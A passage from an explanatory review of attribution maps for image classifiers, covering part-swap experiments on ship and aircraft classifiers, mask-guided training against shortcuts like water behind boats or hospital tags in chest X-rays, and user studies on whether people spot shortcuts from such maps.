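RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and averages the effects, gave the hull no more attribution than its share of the picture's area, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted it. The proportion of changed answers fell from 0.39 to 0.12, but none of the three methods' shares varied by more than 0.05. A share of attribution and a rate of changed answers are different quantities, so comparing their relative changes is more informative than comparing their absolute changes. Reliance on the tint fell by about 70% between the first row and the last, while Grad-CAM's share in excess of the hull's area fell by about 14%, from 0.22 to 0.19.

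The maps are nearly the same for a network that usually fails without the colour shortcut and one that usually succeeds, so they don't help a reader tell the two apart. This is probably partly because the tint and the shape of the hull occupy the same pixels. A network that stopped using the colour may have kept using the shape, in which case a faithful map would stay on the hull.

#### Sensitivity, sufficiency and spuriousness

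Mohammad and Younis tested whether a hull-share of 46% means that the classifier often mistakes a ship for another with a similar hull. They made 476 pictures that combined the hull of one type of ship with the superstructure of another. The classifier named the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, and some other type in the remaining 22% or so.

Changing the hull often changes the classifier's answer, but the hull alone rarely determines it. Swapping in a different hull mostly lowers the classifier's confidence in the right type. This test slightly favours the superstructure, because every swap keeps the original ship's outline, which can also reveal its type.

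Swapping parts of a picture can't show whether a classifier's reliance on a part is *spurious*. The reliance is spurious if the part's connection with the label won't hold in the pictures that matter. Some vessels do have distinctive hulls, and a classifier that reacts to the keel of a sailboat may be working as it should. Mohammad and Younis could call the tints and planted hulls spurious because they had made them spurious themselves, and they leave the question open for the ordinary ships.

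They also tried six training methods that need no information about a shortcut. None detectably reduced the hull-share, though the test could not detect reductions smaller than about 0.04. Pasting ships onto random backgrounds during training, an obvious way to stop a boat classifier from using the water, raised the hull-share by 0.07. Some of the classifier's reliance apparently moved from the water to the hull.

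#### How far the ship results reach

On MARVEL, the hull's share was similar for two other designs, at 46% for a ResNet-50 and 39% for a vision transformer, but it was 31% on a second collection with six types of ship. The method also worked on side views of cars, which the researchers divided into five parts. The roof and windows had by far the most influence, and the wheels had essentially none.

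The correction for seams assumes that pasting from a donor of the same type does as much damage as pasting from a donor of another type. Using badly matched donors hardly changed the corrected result, which supports this assumption. Still, a tanker's hull under a ferry's decks could look wrong in ways that a better-matched pair would not. The edited ships are plausible but not photorealistic. Mohammad and Younis trust the direction of a difference, but they don't trust differences as small as 0.03 to 0.05.

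The method needs rigid objects that all have the same parts and that people photograph from a consistent angle. Testing every combination of parts is practical only up to about eight parts. The method cannot yet be used on animals. It should work on sailboats seen from the side, although sails change shape with the wind and some boats have two sails.

### Parts and their surroundings inside an aircraft classifier

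Swapping a part shows that the classifier reacts to something in that region, and looking inside the network can help identify what. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) does this for a ConvNeXt-Tiny that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a list of 8,192. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

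Sharma examined eight features using the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly. Many had a clear theme, such as landing gear, cockpit windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, but none was entirely clean. A feature for the Boeing 737's rear landing gear also responded to the engine area, and features for cabin windows also responded to the surrounding fuselage. Sharma describes some features as combinations of a part and its context, though in these examples the context is mostly neighbouring parts of the aircraft rather than sky or runway.

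Blurring the region around a feature's strongest response changed the classifier's prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when a random region of the same size was blurred. Switching off the feature itself everywhere in the picture never changed the prediction.

The blurring result is less specific than it looks, because a random region may be mostly sky, and blurring any part of the aircraft might do more damage than blurring sky. The blurred regions were also large, covering up to 9 of the 49 cells in the network's grid. The classifier can probably do without any one feature because several carry similar evidence, as in the either-or rule. The study was small, with eight features hand-picked from one network, but it illustrates why a highlight on a sail is hard to put into words. The network may have one feature for the sail, mast and rigging together, and none for the sail alone.

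### A two-by-two test for the sail

These results suggest how to test the sailboat classifier. The experimenter needs four groups of pictures, with and without a sail, and with and without water. All the boats have a small outboard motor, so that a boat without its mast and sail counts as a motorboat. On land, tall grass hides the part of the hull that the water would hide. Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for three classifiers that choose between "sailboat" and "motorboat":

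| Picture | Right answer | Relies on the sail | Relies on the water | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail, water | Sailboat | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Sail, no water | Sailboat | 93 | 12 | 94 |
| No sail, water | Motorboat | 94 | 10 | 7 |
| No sail, no water | Motorboat | 96 | 95 | 96 |

All three do equally well on sailboats afloat, which make up nearly all the sailboat pictures in an ordinary test set. To compare reliance, convert the accuracies into the percentage of "sailboat" answers. For the first classifier, this gives 95, 93, 6 and 4 from top to bottom. The effect of the sail is the average difference it makes with and without water:

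$$\frac{(95-6)+(93-4)}{2} = 89$$

The effect of water is $\tfrac12[(95-93)+(6-4)] = 2$. For the second classifier, the sail has an effect of 6.5 and the water 84.5.

The third classifier shows why the experiment needs all four groups. Removing the sail from a picture of a boat afloat lowers its "sailboat" answers by 3 points, from 96 to 93, and removing only the water lowers them by 2. It recognises 94% of the sailboats on land, so it would pass a test on boats on trailers, but it also calls 93% of the motorboats on the water sailboats. Its interaction is $96 - 94 - 93 + 4 = -87$, compared with 0 and −1 for the other two.

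The experiment needs the same kind of control as the ship swaps. The control would replace each sail with a sail from another sailboat, and the water with water from another photograph. If swapping one sail for another lowers the "sailboat" answers by 6 points, editing accounts for nearly all of the second classifier's apparent sail effect of 6.5 points. The sails should also vary in colour and shape, or the classifier could pass by recognising white triangles. When a sail is removed, its reflection must be removed too, because the reflection still shows the sail.

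With 200 pictures per group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these three classifiers apart but too large to measure an effect of 2 points. Testing some unedited photographs of boats in yards and motorboats at sea would help to check that the edited ones give similar results.

One would make the attribution maps only after that. A map that highlights the sail is wrong for the second classifier. For the third, it is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't show that the classifier would call almost any boat on a lake a sailboat.

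## Whether models with better-placed attribution maps generalise better

Suppose someone trains fifty sailboat classifiers, measures the share of each one's attribution that falls on the boat, and tests them on images of sailboats in yards and on trailers. If attribution on the boat is evidence that a classifier has learned the class, the classifiers with larger shares should tend to do better.

In most experiments, researchers train some classifiers to put their attribution on the object and check whether these do better under a distribution shift than classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

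### Penalising attribution outside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a well-known version of this training in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person first draws a mask on each training picture, with $m_i = 1$ for pixels that should matter and $m_i = 0$ for the rest. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \sum_i (1-m_i)\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log p_k\right)^2$$

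The first term is the usual classification error. The second penalises the squared gradient at every pixel outside the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. If the gradient is 3 at one pixel of water and zero at all the others, the penalty is $9\lambda$, and training can lower it by making the network less sensitive to that pixel.

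However, the penalty covers only the effect of small changes, so a classifier with the score min(sail, water) would incur no penalty for relying on the water in a picture with plenty of it.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compared this loss with four other ways of using masks. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. ActDiff doesn't use an attribution map at all. It shuffles the pixels outside the mask, which destroys any shapes there but keeps the overall brightness, and then penalises the distance between the network's internal activations $o$ for the shuffled and the original picture:

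$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{shuffled}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two kinds of activation apart, while the classifier learns to fool it. The simplest method, masked training, trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled pictures. All five kinds of network are tested on whole pictures.

### Boats without water

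The most encouraging result comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*. They noticed that when a classifier trained on Pascal VOC recognised a boat, its maps highlighted the water. They collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats, and tested their guided attention network on them.

The method computes a Grad-CAM map $A$ during training. In self-guidance, it erases the highlighted region and penalises any score the class still gets, so the map has to grow until it covers everything that helps identify the class. For images that come with an outline $H$ of the object, it also penalises the squared difference $(A-H)^2$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

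| Test pictures | No guidance | Self-guidance | With 9 boat outlines | With 78 boat outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 83 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Boat without water | 42 | 48 | 64 | 84 |
| Water without boat | 30 | 62 | 68 | 84 |
| Both unusual kinds together | 36 | 55 | 66 | 84 |

The unguided classifier labelled 70% of the pictures of empty water as boats, and its overall accuracy was 36%, worse than a coin flip. Guiding it with outlines of just 78 boats raised accuracy to 84%. The test set had only 100 pictures, but chance can't explain a gain of 48 points.

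In a second experiment, a classifier had to tell which way a nearly symmetrical industrial camera was facing. Without guidance, it was almost always right on pictures like those in training, but did no better than guessing when the viewpoint and background changed. When Li and colleagues guided it by drawing boxes around the details that show the camera's direction in 5% of the training pictures, it got every picture right in both tests.

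Guidance helped in both cases, but it is harder to say whether it helped because the maps moved onto the object. For the unusual boat pictures, the paper shows example maps but doesn't score their placement. Self-guidance alone brought 19 of the 48 points, even though Li and colleagues write that it couldn't move the network's attention away from the water. The outlines also gave the guided network information that the unguided one never had. A useful control would have used the same 78 outlines differently, for example to cut out the boats and paste them onto roads and fields.

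### Smaller gains on other pictures

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues got a more modest result with everyday objects in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*. They trained networks on about 25,000 photographs in ten classes. On every fifth pass through the data, they checked whether the peak of each Grad-CAM map fell on the object. If it did not, they switched off the network's activations outside the object's outline.

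The guided networks did no better on new photographs from the same collection (62.0% against 61.9%), but their maps fell on the objects more often. On six other kinds of picture, including paintings, sketches and clip art, their accuracy was 2.56% higher in relative terms, or a little over one percentage point. This fits the inference, but the effect is small. Zunino and colleagues also expected that guidance at every step would make the network ignore context and lower its accuracy.

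In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce ALIGN, which needs no human masks. A second network, the masker, learns to select a region of the picture so that the classifier is confident when given only that region and unconfident when given only the rest. Training penalises the classifier when its Grad-CAM map differs from the selected region. Hong, Chen and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which combines four photo collections with five classes in common, by training on one collection and testing on another.

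One of ALIGN's best results came from training on LabelMe and testing on Caltech101, where it scored 96.63%, compared with 91.92% for the best rival and 90.04% for ordinary training. ALIGN came first in eight of the twelve possible transfers between datasets, but from SUN09 to Caltech101 it scored only 65.77%, compared with 73.37% for ordinary training and 83.24% for the best rival. Averaged over all twelve, it scored 65.9% and ordinary training 64.6%. The three rivals also use attribution maps in training, and all three averaged less than ordinary training.

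It is also unclear whether ALIGN's masks mark the objects themselves. The masker selects whatever helps the classifier, so if the classifier recognises boats by water, the mask can include the water. Hong and colleagues also tried aligning the maps with the brightness of each pixel, a target unrelated to the class. On held-back Pascal VOC pictures, this gave 86.90%, against 86.91% with the learned masks. The learned masks did better on the other three collections, by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

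In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) extended a training method that matches the map for the correct class to regions that people marked as important. They added terms for the map of the wrong class. For detecting computer-generated faces, the AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651. For detecting fake irises of a kind absent from training, the gain was negligible, from 0.786 to 0.790. On chest X-rays, where training and test images came from the same source, none of the new versions reached the original method's AUC of 0.866.

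Since the starting point was already a guided network, these figures don't measure how much guidance improves on ordinary training. The gain on faces was also narrower than the average suggests, because it came from fakes made by StyleGAN and its successors, one of which had supplied fakes for training. On fakes from two other generators, the version that matches the difference between the two maps scored slightly below the starting point.

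### Crosses and chest X-rays

None of these studies reports how placement and accuracy under shift correlated across networks. Viviano and colleagues measured both for every network they trained, with ten random starts per method. To measure placement, they smoothed the absolute input gradient, kept as many of the highest-valued pixels as the mask contained, and computed the intersection over union with the mask.

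The first task used artificial pictures with one or two small crosses, and the number of crosses determined the class. In training, every picture with one cross also had a small box in the bottom left corner, and every picture with two crosses had the box in the bottom right. These positions were swapped in the test pictures, so a network that relied on the box would misclassify all of them.

Ordinary networks relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. Masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial variant produced networks that could count crosses. GradMask and the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons* kept networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the networks never reached the best accuracy. Across networks, better overlap went with higher AUC. The exception was masked training, whose networks generalised well even though their average map had not moved away from the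 box.

The other two tasks used real chest X-rays and reproduced the shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in hospital data. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source and 90% of those without it came from the other, and the test set reversed this. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture. In the second, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest. The masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

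| Training | Site shortcut: AUC | Site shortcut: overlap | View shortcut: AUC | View shortcut: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With the site shortcut, masked training gave the highest AUC but did not change the overlap. ActDiff raised the overlap by 0.18 but the AUC by only 0.03, which is less than the typical difference between two runs of ordinary training. The mismatch between overlap and AUC was larger with the view shortcut. Masked networks had the worst maps but a far higher AUC than ordinary networks, though it varied a lot between runs. GradMask produced the best maps, but its networks classified no better than chance.

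When Viviano and colleagues plotted every network's AUC against its overlap, the relationship seen in the crosses task did not appear in the X-ray tasks. This led them to doubt whether attribution maps can diagnose a model that has learned a shortcut.

The evidence against a relationship between AUC and overlap is stronger for the view shortcut than for the site shortcut. Across the five rows of the table, the correlation between the two is about 0.5 for site and almost exactly 0 for view. Five averages are too few for either correlation to be reliable, but the site result doesn't rule out a relationship.

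The same experiments also give the maps some support, because those of ordinary networks moved towards the right region when the shortcut was absent from the training data. Viviano and colleagues trained these networks on balanced versions of both datasets, in which neither site nor view predicted the disease. Overlap rose from 0.59 to 0.66 for the heart task and from 0.13 to 0.26 for pneumonia. The AUCs rose from 0.70 to 0.93 and from 0.20 to 0.76, but they aren't directly comparable because the balanced networks also had easier, balanced test sets.

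### Why placement and accuracy came apart

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may have no specific location, which fits their results well. The box in the crosses task occupies one corner, so a network that stops using it should have a visibly different map. But the direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look at once.

The maps may also have been unfaithful. In the crosses task, masked training removed the box from every training picture by shuffling its pixels, and the networks classified the test pictures correctly even though the box pointed to the wrong class. They can hardly have relied on the box much, yet their gradient maps still highlighted it. The same fault could have lowered the masked networks' overlap in the X-ray tasks. One could check this by shuffling the pixels outside the mask in the test pictures and counting how many answers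 change. This would measure each network's reliance on the surroundings without a map, and one could then test whether reliance predicts the AUC better than overlap does.

A third possibility is that the masks were too crude to measure placement properly. If a mask covers a fraction $a$ of the picture, a map that picks the same number of pixels at random gets an expected overlap of roughly

$$\frac{a}{2-a}$$

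A circle that just fits inside a square picture covers 79% of it, so a random map would score 0.65. If the circle in the heart task was close to that size, the ordinary networks' 0.59 was no better than random, and most of the scale was useless for telling good maps from bad ones.

On the balanced pneumonia data, where there was no shortcut to remove, masked training reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50. The boxes may have left out evidence that a network needs, or networks trained on scrambled surroundings may have performed poorly on whole X-rays.

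Finally, guided training may help for reasons unrelated to where the maps fall. Shuffling most of a picture adds a lot of noise, and noise in training often makes networks more robust. Guidance can also just move a problem inside the mask, much as pasting ships onto random backgrounds in HullProbe shifted a classifier's reliance towards the hull. One could isolate the value of the masks by repeating the training with each picture's mask replaced by another picture's.

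Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this control in a study of localisation, *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*. They trained networks to recognise bird species, using boxes around the birds to guide an internal layer, and scored Grad-CAM maps that the training never used directly. The correct boxes raised the localisation score from 0.584 to 0.715. Boxes from other pictures still raised it to 0.619, about a quarter of the gain. That part of the gain doesn't require knowing where the bird is in each picture, since photographers usually put it near the middle. A similar control for accuracy under shift would show how much of the benefit in the X-ray tasks depended on the correct masks.

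### What guided networks can't tell about ordinary ones

People who look at an attribution map usually want to judge a network that had ordinary training. Studies of guidance address a different question, because guidance changes both the map and the network. The made-up figures below show why this matters, with one ordinary and one guided network in each row.

| Ordinary: share on the object | Ordinary: accuracy under shift | Guided: share on the object | Guided: accuracy under shift |
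|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 62% | 0.70 | 72% |
| 0.45 | 58% | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 58% | 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.55 | 62% | 0.85 | 72% |

Guidance raises the share by 0.3 and the accuracy by 10 points. Among the four ordinary networks, the correlation between share and accuracy is zero, so choosing among them by their maps would gain nothing. Pooling all eight networks gives a correlation of 0.87, which could be mistaken for strong support for reading maps.

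The weak relationship in the X-ray tasks comes largely from guided networks, whose training rewards well-placed maps. This training can sometimes improve the map without changing what the network relies on, and the map then stops being informative. Maps might still be informative for networks trained without this reward.

Training can move a network's maps with little or no loss of accuracy. Piland and colleagues, following earlier work on fooling such maps, trained networks to put their maps on the edges of the picture. The networks could still detect fake faces and abnormal X-rays, but most of their maps highlighted the margins. Liang and colleagues' guided bird networks, by contrast, had much better maps than ordinary ones and nearly the same accuracy on pictures from the same source (74.8% against 74.9%). When they trained the map directly, its score rose to 0.769 and accuracy fell to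 73.7%.

Some evidence on networks with ordinary training comes from chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. On findings that radiologists had also located, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell in the right place 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Yet the two networks did about equally well at the new hospitals. At Stanford, the average AUC was 0.824 for the convolutional network and 0.803 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it was 0.893 and 0.886.

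Two networks are too few to establish a correlation, and Grad-CAM seems to describe the transformer poorly, since its maps agreed little with those of LIME and SHAP. Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether they could use the placement of attribution to identify a single network's wrong answers. They divided the share of attribution on the chest by the share of the image the chest covers, then computed the AUC for telling correct positive findings from false ones by this ratio.

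For the convolutional network, this was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. For the transformer, it stayed between 0.522 and 0.536. The network's confidence did better at every hospital. Adding the maps to a confidence-based check calibrated at NIH never improved it by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. For the convolutional network, adding them made the check worse in Hanoi, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

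This measure was never likely to catch false positives for pneumonia, because the chest is a large region and those errors are usually based on something in the lungs too. A smaller region might work better. But the reversal between hospitals would also make it hard to rank networks by their maps, because the sign of the relationship could depend on the test hospital. Much of the reversal probably reflects the mix of diseases at each hospital rather than a change in how the network processes the images.

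### Predicting generalisation from inside the network

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to predict which networks will cope with a distribution shift. Its Circuit Alignment Score compares the internal circuit a network uses to recognise a class in one kind of picture with the circuit it uses in another. The score does not measure where in the picture the evidence lies.

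The method first extracts a circuit for every class and every kind of picture, meaning a sparse set of units and connections that carries the network's answer. It treats the circuits as graphs and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in, say, photographs and the circuit for class $j$ in paintings. With $c$ classes, the score is

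$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

Suppose a network's circuits for sailboats in photographs and in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and its circuits for motorboats have a similarity of 0.7. If the two pairs that mix a sailboat circuit with a motorboat circuit have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is the same-class average minus the mixed average, or $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The same-class average would probably be lower if the network recognised sailboats by the sail in photographs and by a painted sea in paintings. The mixed average would be higher if the network used the same circuit for both kinds of boat.

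Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 networks, combining four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, they computed the score from three kinds of picture and measured accuracy on the fourth. They compared the score with about two dozen other predictors on PACS and two larger collections. The table gives the rank correlation with accuracy under shift for some of the predictors.

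| Predictor | Pictures needed | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | Source | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back source pictures | Source | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between networks (ALine-D) | Source and unlabelled target | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | Source | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Sharpness of the training loss | Source | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

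A related circuit method, CSS, reached a correlation of 0.98 on PACS with a vision transformer, but it needs images from the new domain. Some of the score's success could come from differences between strong and weak architectures, which can be detected without a circuit. But the correlation was still between 0.91 and 0.95 across training methods within one architecture, so those differences don't fully explain it.

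The paper also proves that the ranking approaches the true one as the number of source domains grows. But the proof assumes what is in question, that networks with higher accuracy under shift have higher scores, so only the experiments support the method. The score also needs several kinds of source picture. With only one, the correlation dropped to between 0.39 and 0.52, worse than using accuracy on held-back pictures.

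This comparison doesn't include map placement as a predictor. The second row shows the baseline that placement would have to beat. Better-trained networks may well have both better maps and higher accuracy everywhere, so a correlation between placement and accuracy under shift would be weak evidence by itself. A fair test would be to outline the objects in the source pictures, score the maps of the same 48 networks against those outlines, and check whether the scores improve on the ranking that ordinary test accuracy gives.

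## Whether people find shortcuts by reading attribution maps

The best-known evidence that people can find a shortcut with attribution maps comes from a wolf and husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to rely on snow. They showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again.

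| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow because they looked again or were asked the same question twice. The snow was also easy to see. Nearly half of the students named it before seeing a map, and both of the classifier's errors were consistent with it relying on snow.

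*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the wolf task with control groups. Each of 242 participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. Most groups also saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so recognising the animals didn't help. Participants without maps predicted 61.6% of the answers correctly on average, and those with Grad-CAM maps 82.5%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad maps also helped significantly. To check whether just having something extra to look at would help, one control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, made without using the classifier. That group scored only 58.6%, so the improvement came from what the other maps showed about the classifier.

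The same researchers also tested a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six attribution methods helped people predict its answers. The researchers suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a viewer doesn't know whether the network responds to their width or their shape.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

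People checking a real classifier may have no particular shortcut in mind. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested how much this matters in a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and told only one about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were normal, and others relied on a planted signal.

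Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training pictures or only the classifier's predictions. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something the user has named, such as a hospital tag. The user collects pictures of the concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction $v$ in the network's internal activations $h$ that separates them from other pictures. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is then

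$$\nabla_h S_c \cdot v$$

which is positive if moving the activations towards the concept raises the class score. The influential training pictures are those that the method estimates had the most effect on the network's error for a given test picture.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
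|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who hadn't been warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores led to rejection, with a median of 2.

The SmoothGrad maps had some effect on unwarned participants, who gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with the maps and 4 without them, while the rating of the normal models stayed at 4. But a one-point difference is hard to interpret, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty models one point higher than the normal ones. A rating of 3 also doesn't show that anyone had found the planted signal. The study included no other kind of attribution map, and Grad-CAM, which did best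 in the wolf task, might have done better here too.

Some later studies test only people who know what to look for. Participants in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) were given an explanation of shortcuts that used the example of the wolves and the snow, then asked to mark the concepts that a classifier shouldn't be using. This is a reasonable way to test a repair tool, but success wouldn't show that users would notice the problem without a warning.

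### Predicting and correcting a classifier

Other experiments measure whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers or catch its mistakes. Someone who understands what the classifier relies on should do better at both tasks. But neither is quite the same as finding a shortcut, since a classifier with a shortcut can be right about nearly every picture from its usual source.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Those who also saw LRP maps of the 12 examples predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).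 Even with maps, participants did worse than chance on the photographs that the network got wrong. Most participants overestimated the network. Across all groups, they predicted a correct result 67.3% of the time, but the network was right on only 42.9% of the photographs.

The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% among participants without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. If the network relied on the animals' legs, the maps improved people's understanding of it. But the same shift would make people less likely to think of a shortcut that has no specific location in the image, such as brightness.

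In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 people a more practical task. Participants saw a photograph with a network's answer and confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the answer. Others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. A further group saw a map from a separate program that highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, including those about pictures that the researchers had altered to make the network misclassify them.

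| Shown besides the answer and its confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The maps did better on unaltered pictures of everyday objects and animals, weighted by how often each kind occurs. People with confidence scores alone reached about 85%, and maps added two to four points. But the map of the main object was among those that helped, so at least part of the benefit may come from directing people's eyes to the object, which requires no information about the classifier.

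Maps that fitted the object well didn't help people much more than maps that fitted it badly. For Grad-CAM on the everyday pictures, the correlation between this fit and how often people decided correctly was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the measure. In the other comparisons it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Even machine learning researchers did worse with maps than with similar training pictures. The five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0% right and the six who used training pictures got 76.7%, though eleven people are too few to say much about the size of that difference.

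*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports that they rated heatmaps favourably but gained little accuracy from them in the most rigorous studies. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons got 82.5% of diagnoses right by themselves, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

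Newer user studies often don't test for this kind of understanding. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from the highlighted part of a picture. They then saw the whole picture with its correct label and chose the clearest and most accurate heatmap. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw heatmaps for photographs that contained at least two kinds of object and said which one the model was focusing on. A plausible map can score well on either task even if it isn't faithful to the model.

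### How a reassuring map ends the search

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes and to look harder for faults in evidence that doesn't. Someone who expects a sailboat classifier to use the sail has no obvious reason to investigate further when the map highlights the sail. A map that highlights the water is unexpected, so it prompts the viewer to ask about the training pictures and perhaps test the classifier on boats ashore. The viewer may therefore examine the second map much more closely than the first, even if the two are equally unreliable.

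Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured how readily people accept an explanation. In one of their experiments, 50 participants saw Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of bird species and judged whether its predictions were correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half of the predictions are correct, the probability that an accepted one is correct is

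$$\frac{0.724}{0.724 + 0.672} \approx 0.52$$

so a participant's approval was worth almost nothing. With everyday pictures, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%, which gives a probability of 0.56.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but their experiment can't show how much the maps contributed, because it had no group without explanations and people may be inclined to accept a computer's answer anyway. Lai and Tan made that comparison in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), using a program that identifies fake reviews. Highlighting words in the review increased people's trust in the program's answers, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Although this was a text task, it suggests that uninformative highlights can still persuade people.

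*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, reports that people tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights an informative part of the picture. This inference is unreliable because a network can use the right part of a bird and still misidentify the species, or identify the species correctly from the branch the bird is sitting on.

Maps don't always increase trust, though. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), saliency maps made people more willing to believe that a model might be wrong. Seeing the maps helped them predict its answers when it was wrong but made their predictions worse when it was right. The researchers think that people normally assume a model sees a picture as they do, and that the maps weaken this assumption. The two sets of findings are compatible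 if people become more doubtful when a map looks odd and less doubtful when it looks sensible. None of these experiments tested that directly, for example by showing people equally misleading maps that highlighted either the sail or the water and recording how long they kept investigating.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

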